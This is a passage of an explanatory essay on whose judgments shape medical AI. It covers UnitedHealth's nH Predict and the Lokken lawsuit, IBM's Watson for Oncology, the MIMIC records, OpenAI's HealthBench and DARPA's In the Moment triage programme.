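The length of a nursing-home stay is another convenient number for insurers to predict. Patients who leave hospital after a stroke or a broken hip often need weeks of nursing and therapy before they can manage at home. Records show how many days earlier patients stayed, but not how many they needed.

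The software nH Predict estimates these stays. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought in 2020. Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that UnitedHealth renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024. naviHealth's clients sell Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to the government's Medicare insurance for older people. The government pays these plans a fixed monthly amount per member, as KFF Health News explains in *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, so the insurer pays for every extra day in a nursing home out of its own income.

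A 2023 investigation on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health-news site STAT, describes how nH Predict works. The software uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities to find similar people in a database of 6 million patients, which naviHealth built over years of working with hospitals and nursing homes. It then produces a six-page report with an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. At the time, naviHealth had published no study of how well the predictions worked in practice.

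The length of a past stay reflects who was paying as well as how fast the patient recovered. For decades nursing homes earned more by keeping people longer, and some billed for care that patients didn't need. Tom Scully, who founded naviHealth, said that many Medicare Advantage patients used to stay 20 days because Medicare's rules allowed it. His company then offered to manage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they left hospital and share any savings with the insurer. Stays may have been too long when nursing homes earned more by extending them, and too short when naviHealth shared in the savings. Neither kind of stay, nor an average of the two, shows when a patient was ready to go home. The VA's kidney model may have had a similar problem, since its testers suspected that doctors' practice patterns affected what it learned.

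Even an unbiased estimate can do harm if an insurer uses it as a limit. Suppose five similar patients need stays of 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 days. The average is 20, which is useful to a family arranging help at home. But if the insurer stops paying after 20 days and patients leave when payment ends, the last two go home too early, and the recorded stays are 12, 16, 20, 20 and 20 days. If those stays are used for the next prediction, it falls to 17.6 days. If that becomes the new limit for patients with the same needs, the following prediction is about 16.2 days, even though nobody is recovering faster.

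That decline depends on patients leaving when payment ends, and on the company feeding the stays it managed back into the database it uses for predictions. There is no public evidence that nH Predict's estimates have fallen in this way. But the example shows why records of managed stays are a poor measure of need, and why it matters whether staff treat the estimate as a guide or a deadline.

### Guide or deadline?

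Ross and Herman found cases in which payment ended very close to the predicted date. Dolores Millam, a Wisconsin woman covered by the group's insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, broke her leg in 2020. Her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The software predicted a 15-day stay, and the insurer stopped paying a few days after the predicted date, when staff still needed a mechanical hoist to move her. She stayed almost three months. Her bill came to nearly $40,000, and a judge later ruled that her insurance should cover all of it.

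KFF Health News describes a Connecticut patient, Judith Sullivan, whose nH Predict report omitted her surgical wound and the stairs to her front door. She also appealed to a judge, who sided with UnitedHealthcare. Reporters and lawyers hear mostly from people who think their insurer has wronged them, so these cases can't show how often patients lose coverage too soon.

*Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (Hilton, 2026) recounts a STAT report that managers had set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the software's prediction. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, which would leave almost no room for differences between patients. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) adds that employees who missed the target risked discipline. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry, and his account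 also draws on STAT's reporting.

UnitedHealth Group denies that the nH Predict software makes coverage decisions. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool that helps families and staff plan for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment in time. About 2,000 care coordinators, all nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals, can approve coverage but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who review the patient's records against Medicare's criteria. The company says these physicians don't rely on nH Predict.

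The same document acknowledges that care coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates when they review whether a patient still needs to stay. Even if a physician makes every denial, the software may therefore affect when a patient first risks one. Ross and Herman also obtained records of a 2019 case in which a naviHealth medical director cited the software's estimate of 16.6 days while arguing that an 85-year-old patient of another insurer no longer qualified for coverage. This is one case, from just before naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth, but it is hard to reconcile with a strict separation between the estimate and the decision. The doctors in Obermeyer's study were also free to depart from a score, but they mostly followed it.

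Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to base such decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. An insurer may still use an algorithm, but only if it accounts for those circumstances. UnitedHealthcare told KFF Health News that its practices already complied.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other members or their families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny care, and they want to represent everyone who lost benefits this way.

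The complaint says the companies knew that the software had a 90% error rate, a figure often repeated in news reports. Potter explains that this is the share of denials reversed after patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure can't be applied to those who don't. It also measures the insurer's decisions, not how far the software's predictions were from the time patients needed. Because so few patients appeal, very few denials get an outside check.

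In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the lawsuit's claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about insurance claims. The remaining legal claims depend on whether the company kept that promise, so the court doesn't have to decide whether nH Predict's estimates were medically sound.

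This narrowing limited what the plaintiffs could learn about the data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also identify the developers and the members of its internal AI review board, and produce records of the savings it expected when it bought naviHealth. But Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled that the software's underlying data, rules, source code and medical guidelines were irrelevant to a contract dispute, so UnitedHealth can keep them private.

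Elkins also ordered the company to produce documents from as early as 2017, two years before it began using nH Predict, so that the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. She cited a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase can't be attributed to the software alone, because naviHealth took over managing these patients' care in July 2019, the same month UnitedHealth began using its predictions. A new manager with stricter reviewers could have raised denials without any algorithm.

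UnitedHealth got an extra month to produce the documents. In May, Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, and set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. On 1 September, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), she allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence, extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps, so the December dates may have changed.

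The amendment concerns what members paid for their insurance. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that they overpaid, since they would have paid less had they known that software would replace the promised review. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine in response, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. Elkins let the company raise this defence, but it may still fail.

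No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny coverage or whether it broke its contracts. Elkins expressly left the first question for later. The judges who ruled on individual patients' appeals decided only whether those patients qualified for more care. The plaintiffs could win at trial without anyone outside the company learning who the 6 million patients in the database were, or how many of them went home because an insurer had stopped paying.

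## Leading hospitals: Watson for Oncology and the Boston intensive-care records

IBM advertised the source of Watson for Oncology, a program that suggested treatments for cancer patients, whereas UnitedHealth can keep the records behind nH Predict private. In press releases, IBM celebrated that the program's only trainers were doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, one of the world's most renowned cancer hospitals. By 2017 more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreed to use it, though only two American hospitals had adopted it. These figures come from an investigation by the health-news site STAT, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

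### How the doctors trained it

After a doctor or nurse typed in a patient's details, Watson showed recommended treatments in green, alternatives worth considering in orange and treatments it advised against in red. A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had determined these colours by deciding which facts about a patient mattered and which treatment should follow from them. Watson also listed journal articles relevant to each option, which made the advice look like a summary of worldwide research, although the articles did not determine the colours.

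STAT's reporters watched one training session, on bladder cancer. Three of the hospital's oncologists met with five IBM engineers to discuss patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder rarely cured such patients. The group then considered more chemotherapy combined with radiation. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation specialist, complained that "you don't know if something should be in green without evidence", but the group still had to pick the colours.

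The team planned to reinforce these choices in later sessions with the cases of real patients from the hospital. Watson learned which treatment the hospital's doctors preferred, and their preference served as a proxy label for the treatment that works best. It did not learn from those patients' outcomes, such as whether they outlived similar patients who had a different treatment.

Learning from patient outcomes would have required far more data than one hospital has. Lynda Chin led a separate project with IBM at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which spent more than $60 million on the project before shelving it. She told STAT that even 10,000 lung-cancer patients were too few to show which kinds of patient respond to which drug, and that IBM had no network of hospitals to supply more data.

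Some of Watson's training cases were invented. According to internal IBM slides described in a 2018 STAT report, reposted by the AI Incident Database, Watson's errors came from training with a small number of "synthetic" cases, meaning hypothetical patients, and the advice for each type of cancer came from a few specialists and not from "guidelines or evidence". Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it had started with real patients' data and that IBM had later opted for synthetic cases, according to the Advisory Board (2018). Invented cases can cover situations that a hospital seldom sees, but they include only the complications that their writers think of.

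### Whose recommendation is it?

The hospital's doctors were open about their influence. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called it "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that long experience with thousands of patients is the next best thing to randomised trials. He wanted doctors who rarely see a particular cancer to benefit from that experience. This is a reasonable defence of what Coyne calls extension, in which people apply their judgment to more cases than they could handle in person.

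IBM described the product differently. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran its health division, told STAT that "the bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have", though IBM later said that she had meant Watson in general. A medical director at a Florida hospital that used the program told patients that they were getting "a worldwide consultation", and the head of a New Jersey hospital group, also a customer, thought it drew on how doctors around the world treat colon cancer.

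Researchers who tested Watson also disagreed about what its green label meant. *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology, a Cognitive Computing Decision Support System* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2018) defines it as Memorial Sloan Kettering's preferred approach. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a treatment supported by strong evidence. The second paper adds that Watson, unlike a local expert, "does not have personal preferences" and so might win the trust of patients who suspect their doctors of overtreating them. Careful users misunderstood what the hospital had contributed even though its name was public.

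### How often local doctors agreed

Most published research on Watson compares its advice with the treatment local doctors chose for the same patients. The match rate depends heavily on whether researchers count only green treatments or orange ones too. In *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021), the rate was 81.5% when both were counted and 52.7% with green alone. The table shows four of the individual studies.

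| Country and cancer | Patients | Green only | Green or orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| South Korea, colon | 656 | 48.9% | 65.8% |
| South Korea, stomach | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| China, lung | 149 | 42.3% | 65.8% |

The Chinese figures leave out another 33 lung-cancer patients for whom Watson could give no advice. Agreement also varied by cancer type within a single hospital. *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a Chinese study of 362 patients, found 96% agreement for ovarian cancer and 12% for stomach cancer.

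Many mismatches had more to do with local conditions than with medical judgment. *Reasons for discordance in treatment approaches*, by Liang, Li and colleagues, reviewed 11 Chinese studies, nine of which gave reasons. The most common reason, given in seven of the nine, was that a drug was unavailable locally or that doctors used it for an unapproved purpose. Cost also contributed to mismatches. A poster at a 2017 conference in South Korea reported that the national insurance system did not cover the breast-cancer treatment that Watson recommended most often.

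Other mismatches came from established local practice. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019), the South Korean stomach-cancer study, lists the reason for each of the 38 cases in which doctors did not choose Watson's green option. In 19 of them, the doctors had chosen S-1, a chemotherapy drug that is routine in South Korea but not in the United States. According to pharmaphorum's *Studies show IBM Watson reaches mostly same cancer decisions as doctors*, IBM attributed a similarly low match for stomach cancer at the same hospital to differences between South Korean guidelines and those where Watson was trained.

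In the Chinese lung-cancer study, two local practices explained 41 of the 51 mismatches. Doctors usually gave chemotherapy and radiation one after the other, whereas Watson advised giving them together, and they sometimes used two Chinese drugs in place of foreign ones. If Watson had listed these as acceptable options, the match rate would have been 93.2%. Liu and colleagues say that Chinese patients are often too frail to have both treatments at once, though their study did not test this.

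Watson's advice often seemed too harsh for older patients. In the South Korean colon-cancer study, it matched the doctors' choices for 63.8% of patients under 70 and 20.2% of those 70 or older. The match rate also fell with age in India, though not in the Chinese lung-cancer study. Patients who reach a leading New York hospital may be fitter than others of the same age, which would make aggressive treatment look more suitable than it is elsewhere. This is a guess, but if it is right, Watson's advice reflects the hospital's patients as well as its doctors.

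One result suggests that Watson's mismatches with Chinese doctors had a narrower source than American practice in general. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 studies of Watson, including one of 1,977 Chinese breast-cancer patients in which Watson's recommendations matched the doctors' in 56% of cases. The doctors attributed a third of the mismatches to Watson departing from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. Some of those departures may have been out-of-date advice, and others the preferences of a single hospital.

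### Who was right?

A match rate shows how similar two sets of decisions are. It would count a mistake shared by Watson and the local doctors as a success, and Watson's improvement on a poor decision as a failure.

The highest and lowest agreement rates in STAT's investigation show how little this measure reveals. At a Danish hospital, Watson's advice matched the oncologists' choices about 33% of the time, and they dropped the project because they thought it gave too much weight to American studies. At a Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's advice nearly 100% of the time. The Mongolian patients may well have gained the most, since generalists would otherwise have chosen their treatment, but nobody there had the expertise to notice advice that didn't suit them.

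The 93% agreement rate from India, reported in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), was calculated after the hospital's panel of specialists had reconsidered the cases in which Watson and the doctors originally disagreed. The panel did not know which treatment was Watson's. Before this review, Watson and the doctors agreed on 79% of the 514 patients whose cancer had not spread, The Hospitalist reports, and they disagreed more often about the other 124. There was good reason for the review, because some decisions dated from 2014 and treatments had changed by the time Watson assessed the cases in 2016. But the panel did not reconsider the cases in which Watson and the doctors had agreed, so the review could only raise the agreement rate. Several of the study's authors worked for IBM.

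Survival would be a better test, and some studies have reported it. Wu and colleagues cite one in which stomach-cancer patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. But doctors chose the treatments, and they may depart from standard advice most often when a patient is very ill and would die sooner whatever the treatment. South Korea's record points the other way, since its stomach-cancer patients survive longer than those in Western countries even though their doctors often reject the American approach. That comparison is weak too, because countries differ in how early they find the disease.

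The most informative study is *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), from Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. It compared Watson's green option with the treatment the hospital's doctors had given. Where the two differed, experienced oncologists judged both without knowing which was which.

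| Verdict | Treatment pairs |
|---|---|
| Identical, so not judged | 166 |
| Different, both acceptable | 53 |
| Only the local doctors' choice acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's choice acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

When the panel accepted only one of the two choices, it was the local doctors' about 70% of the time. The split was nearly even for breast cancer, at 18 to 15, but for lung cancer it favored the local doctors 19 to 4. If doctors had followed Watson blindly, it would have improved some decisions but made more of them worse.

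Even this study could not show which treatment was better for the patient. The panel came from the same hospital and defined "acceptable" as consistent with that hospital's practice, which favoured the local doctors. The researchers also left out cases in which Watson's treatment was unavailable in Thailand, which favoured Watson, and IBM paid for the study.

In an American study of 88 breast-cancer cases, Wu and colleagues report that doctors new to the disease chose a treatment matching Watson's advice 62.5% of the time on their own and 87.9% of the time after seeing it. Breast-cancer experts matched it 80.8% of the time both before and after. If Memorial Sloan Kettering's preferences are sound, this is the sharing of expertise that Seidman hoped for. But the least experienced doctors would also be the most likely to adopt preferences that suit New York better than other places.

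### Customising and selling Watson

IBM told STAT that hospitals could adapt Watson to local drugs, costs and practices. Bumrungrad replaced the American guidelines for stomach cancer with Japanese ones. After that, its doctors saw little point in the advice. "Our doctors say, this treatment is our own treatment, we know that," said Nan Chen, who managed the programme. This is a problem for any such product, because specialists gain little from a program that repeats their own habits, and hospitals without specialists have nobody to adapt it.

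The internal slides that STAT reported on in 2018 also mentioned "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. Memorial Sloan Kettering said these arose while IBM was testing the system and that no patient had received them. It added that Watson was meant to supplement a doctor's judgment. IBM called the report "not an accurate or timely representation" and said 230 hospitals were using its cancer and genetics products, according to Fortune (2018). In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

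### One Boston hospital's intensive-care patients

Memorial Sloan Kettering's influence spread through a commercial product, while Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, gained influence by sharing its patient records for free. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) remove the names from the records and publish them as a database called MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). The 2016 version covers more than 40,000 patients who stayed in the hospital's intensive-care units between 2001 and 2012. Researchers can use the database after taking a short course and signing an agreement.

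Few hospitals offer comparable records, so MIMIC became a standard dataset for building and comparing intensive-care models. Those models also reflect the Boston hospital's practices, such as when its doctors order blood tests.

Massachusetts is also one of three states, with California and New York, that dominate published American research on medical AI, as Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz found in a 2020 study in *JAMA*. They could identify the patients' states in 56 studies of deep-learning models (large neural networks). They counted only published studies, so their figures do not show whose data went into the products hospitals buy.

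Clinical AI data is also concentrated in a few countries. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which more than half of the datasets used for clinical AI came from the United States or China. It also cites a count of public datasets of clinical text, such as doctors' notes, in which none of the datasets with a stated origin came from Africa or Oceania.

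Still, there are good reasons to prefer open records from one hospital to closed records from many. Anyone can repeat a result obtained with MIMIC, look for what went wrong and ask how the hospital produced the data. Giancotti and colleagues describe an MIT course in which students learn how such data are produced by working alongside intensive-care clinicians. Such teaching is rare: of the 36 American health-AI programmes they examined, 29 advertised that they taught some ethics, but only eight covered where data comes from or how that limits a model.

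Closed systems can spread widely before anyone finds their faults. Giancotti and colleagues describe a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that came with the most widely used electronic record system in the United States. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Training the model on data from more hospitals might not have prevented these faults, but earlier external validation would have exposed them.

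Open access to MIMIC doesn't make its Boston patients typical. Researchers can test a model built on MIMIC against eICU, another open database, which has records from more than 200 American hospitals. This is a much better way to check whether the model depends on one hospital's habits than testing it on a second sample from Boston, but it can't show whether the model would work in Nairobi or Seoul. A model can also pass an outside test overall and still fail some patients, as the copy of the VA kidney-injury model did in Michigan.

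### The doctors behind HealthBench

Chatbots that answer medical questions raise the problem in a different form, because somebody has to decide what a good answer is. OpenAI's HealthBench test, released in 2025, uses marking criteria that 262 doctors wrote for 5,000 health conversations. A criterion might award points for telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance. Another language model then checks each reply against the criteria and adds up the points.

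The 262 doctors had practised in 60 countries between them, so they were a far more diverse group than Watson's trainers, though not necessarily a representative one. The description would be accurate even if 200 of them had worked only in the United States and the other 62 had covered the remaining 59 countries. Watson's advice often failed to suit local conditions, and OpenAI did include a set of conversations that test for this, for example by checking whether a reply accounts for the medicines and services a user can obtain.

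OpenAI also compared the automated marking with doctors' verdicts on whether replies met the criteria, and found that the marking model agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. This supports using a model as the marker, but doctors disagreed often enough that matching them is a modest standard. For 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, OpenAI required several doctors to agree that a criterion applied. Most of the others belong to a single conversation and had no such check, so a chatbot can gain or lose points based on one doctor's view of what it should say.

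## Military medics: DARPA's triage programme

Doctors broadly agree about most health questions, so OpenAI could ask them to write down what a good reply contains. In battlefield medicine, experienced medics who face the same casualties sometimes disagree about triage, which means deciding who gets care first when casualties outnumber the people who can treat them. In 2022 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, announced a programme called In the Moment to build software for such decisions. The software is supposed to decide as particular trusted people would. DARPA chooses this standard deliberately and in public, whereas men became the standard in the veterans' medical records because they were most of the patients.

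### When experts disagree

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the 2017 mass shooting at a Las Vegas concert. One nearby hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds, and a small team had to rank them within hours, with few resources and little guidance.

Developers usually test software against answers that experts agree are correct. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) argues that hard triage decisions have no such answers, and borrows a test from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so engineers accept a computer-drawn edge if it falls within the spread of the human ones. The In the Moment programme likewise checks whether the software's decisions fall within the range of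 those that trusted people make.

DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), asks for software that could eventually make triage decisions without human supervision. It gives two examples of long-term uses, though it tells contractors not to build either directly. In one, soldiers with little medical training rely on software modelled on "carefully chosen" experts, who become the standard for the whole force. In the other, the software imitates the senior surgeon who runs a field hospital.

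DARPA expected the pool of trusted people in its evaluations to be small, perhaps three to five, and they did not have to agree with one another. But the goal for the programme's first phase was to match the largest cluster of similar people in the pool, so an expert with unusual priorities would have no influence on the result. Pooling chatbot ratings can exclude a minority in much the same way.

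Medics can disagree about a question even when it has a right answer. They may disagree because nobody has measured which option saves more lives, or because some of them have forgotten a rule. DARPA's premise that there is no right answer fits best where medics know the facts and the rules but still weigh values differently.

### From a medic's answers to a software setting

The programme's researchers first measure what DARPA calls key decision-making attributes. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* defines these as the factors other than competence that shape an expert's hard decisions, such as values or how the expert handles uncertainty.

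*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of the programme's teams profiled medics' preferences. Medics read a scene with several casualties and chose from a list of actions. One attribute was the priority a medic gives to saving as many lives as possible. A medic who scores high may treat several moderately injured patients, while a low scorer treats the one closest to death. The team estimated that an accurate profile needed 30 to 50 answers per person in each scenario, but it asked far fewer questions and used a smoothing technique to turn each medic's answers into a curve. The curve shows how strong a preference is and how consistently the medic holds it.

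The software answers the same questions and gets its own curve. The researchers compare the medic's curve, P, with the software's, Q, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of the two curves, and KL(P‖M) is the average of log(P/M), weighted by P. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the curves are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In a simplified case with two options, suppose a medic chooses to save the larger group 80% of the time. Software that does so 80% of the time has a divergence of 0 from this medic. At 50% the divergence is 0.07, and at 20% it is 0.28.

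Because the measure compares overall patterns, it can miss disagreements about individual patients. If the medic and the software each save the larger group in eight cases out of ten, the divergence is 0 even if they aren't the same eight cases. DARPA's call for proposals was stricter, asking for software that shows an attribute in the same situations as the medic.

The next step is to make a language model match the target. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes an early method that works through the model's instructions. To get high fairness, for example, the method gives positive weight to the choices the model makes when told to be very fair and negative weight to those it makes when told to be unfair. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by the contractor Kitware, describes a later system in which a language model scores each possible action on each attribute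 and a separate statistical step makes the recommendation. Another contractor's software retrieves past triage decisions that fit both the casualty and the target profile.

Changing a model's instructions is much quicker than the retraining that RLHF requires, so the same model can imitate different medics on the same day. The instructions also make it easy to inspect which priorities the model is meant to follow. But the model still has to assess how fair an action is, and it learned to do so from text and ratings by people DARPA did not choose. Those people's judgments, which the instructions don't show, therefore affect how the software applies the medics' priorities.

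### The four attributes

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) reports the programme's evaluation of four attributes. The examples in the table are illustrations, not questions from the study.

| Attribute | What it measures | Example of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation | Treating the victim of an attack before the injured attacker |
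| Affiliation focus | How far a medic ranks patients by how closely they are connected to the medic's own military unit | Treating a comrade before a stranger |
| Personal safety | How far a medic puts their own safety first when there is danger during triage | Waiting for the shooting to stop before reaching a casualty |
| Search or stay | How far a medic puts finding more casualties ahead of treating the current ones | Leaving a patient to check the next building |

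The setting can reverse a decision. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both hurt. The baseline version of the software, which has no target, treats the thief first because his injuries are more serious. A version set to a high level of "moral desert", an attribute much like merit focus, treats the other person first because he has more "moral merit". A poster by Kitware (2025) shows a similar reversal, in which the baseline chooses a patient whose abdominal wound needs more immediate attention and the aligned version chooses someone else.

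### What the medics preferred

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard in Richmond and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, and analysed 64 of them. Fifty-two of the 75 were combat medics. The others included emergency medical technicians, nurses, physician assistants and paramedics, but the published breakdown lists no doctors.

Each participant first answered the questions that measure the attributes. The researchers then showed them decisions by the baseline and by two versions of the software, an aligned one whose target was close to the participant's own profile and a misaligned one whose target was distant from it. Participants rated how much they trusted each decision-maker and had to choose which one they would let decide for them.

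Trust was slightly higher when alignment was closer. The correlation was 0.22 when the software matched a single attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. DARPA originally set targets of 0.3 for the first phase and 0.5 for the second, but it used a somewhat different correlation measure, so the comparison is rough.

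The forced choices look far more impressive, with participants picking the aligned version over the baseline 85% of the time, which equals DARPA's target for the second phase. The two results are compatible because a medic who trusts the aligned version only a little more than the baseline may still choose it every time. Chatbot developers lose the same information about the strength of a preference when they reduce ratings to wins and losses.

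These results are good evidence that the software can imitate differences between medics and that medics notice them. McVay and colleagues also found that the question-based scores predicted behaviour in a virtual-reality emergency, including the order in which people treated casualties. That makes it less likely that the attributes appear only in answers to questions, though the researchers give no figures for how well the scores predicted behaviour.

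Kitware describes DARPA's aim as raising the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI from 60% to 85%. In DARPA's call for proposals, however, the percentages refer to how often triage professionals prefer the aligned software to the baseline. The professionals have to pick one even if they would never trust either with a patient, so their preference doesn't show that they would delegate decisions to it.

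Participants in the experiments that Cohn and colleagues describe didn't know whether they were judging a person or a machine. This prevented opinions about AI from distorting the comparison, but it also means the ratings don't show how much medics would trust a decision-maker they knew was software. Smith and colleagues cite conflicting research on that question. In one study people preferred humans to make life-and-death decisions, while in another participants were more willing to delegate to an AI, partly because they thought it had fewer intentions of its own.

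Cohn and colleagues report that in an earlier round with 32 military and civilian medical staff, alignment did not predict trust at all. They attribute this partly to having too few questions and to scenarios that left people unsure how to apply their own priorities. After they added injury scores and revised the software, alignment predicted trust for the attribute about saving the most lives, but not clearly for one about patients' later quality of life. It predicted trust for both only after they devised a new way to measure the attributes and recalculated the results. A method chosen after a disappointing result needs a fresh test, even though improving measures is a normal part of research. The evaluation by McVay and colleagues provides some reassurance, although it used different attributes.

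None of these experiments shows that the aligned software made better decisions. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision, and explains that the programme looks for the basis of that trust in human characteristics, not in technical measures such as error rates. People may simply trust anyone who agrees with them. Smith and colleagues tested 263 civilians with no medical training and found that they, too, trusted an AI more when its triage choices matched their own, with 1.87 times the odds of a higher trust rating. If untrained people show the same effect, a medic's trust is not evidence that the software has captured expertise.

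DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) says the goal is AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so", but the evaluation measured only their willingness to trust it.

### British trials and a move into cybersecurity

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trials with DARPA's tools in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how medics first answered questions at a computer and then worked through simulated mass-casualty scenes in virtual reality. The AI played a lead medic whose priorities either matched or conflicted with theirs. The medics decided whether they would delegate to this lead medic, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

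The British trials measured merit focus, affiliation focus, and the priority medics gave to the number of lives saved and to patients' quality of life afterwards. Dstl published an account of the trials in March 2026 without results. In it, Dstl argues that medics who are confident enough to delegate could get more patients treated sooner.

DARPA had planned to spend the second phase on mass-casualty triage. Kitware now describes its second-phase work as cybersecurity, where defenders have to weigh keeping data confidential against keeping systems running. For example, disconnecting a hospital's network during an attack might protect patients' records but leave doctors unable to read them. DARPA wants to know whether its method works in other fields where experts disagree. The software would again copy the priorities of people other than those affected.

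### Who sets the target?

Medics both supply the target in these experiments and judge the result. Wounded soldiers, civilians and enemy prisoners have no part in either. Their absence matters little for an attribute such as search or stay, where patients and medics mostly want the same thing and experience helps, but it matters a great deal for merit focus and affiliation focus, which measure how willing a medic is to put one patient ahead of another for reasons other than medical need.

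International law already covers much of this. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment for wounded soldiers, and it protects the enemy's wounded as well as a country's own. A medic with a high affiliation focus who treats a comrade's broken arm before an enemy's severed artery breaks this rule, and so would software that copied the medic. Making a wounded enemy wait because he started the fight also breaks it.

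The conflict is smaller when injuries are equally serious, since medical urgency then can't settle who goes first. Dstl's question about affiliation assumes comparable injuries. McVay and colleagues' definition has no such condition, and they don't report how strongly their participants favoured their own units. If nearly all participants put medical need first, aligned software would do so too. But in the example of the thief, the baseline followed medical urgency and the aligned version did not.

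There is a serious argument for having the software follow the person in charge. DARPA points out that the senior surgeon at a field hospital would probably be responsible for every decision made there, including the software's, and it seems unfair to make someone answer for choices they would never have made. The wounded also can't discuss priorities while they are bleeding. But a surgeon who is responsible for a decision must still obey the law, and researchers could ask former patients or civilians about priorities long before a battle. In Coyne's terms, medics can supply evidence about what works without having authority to decide on behalf of the wounded.

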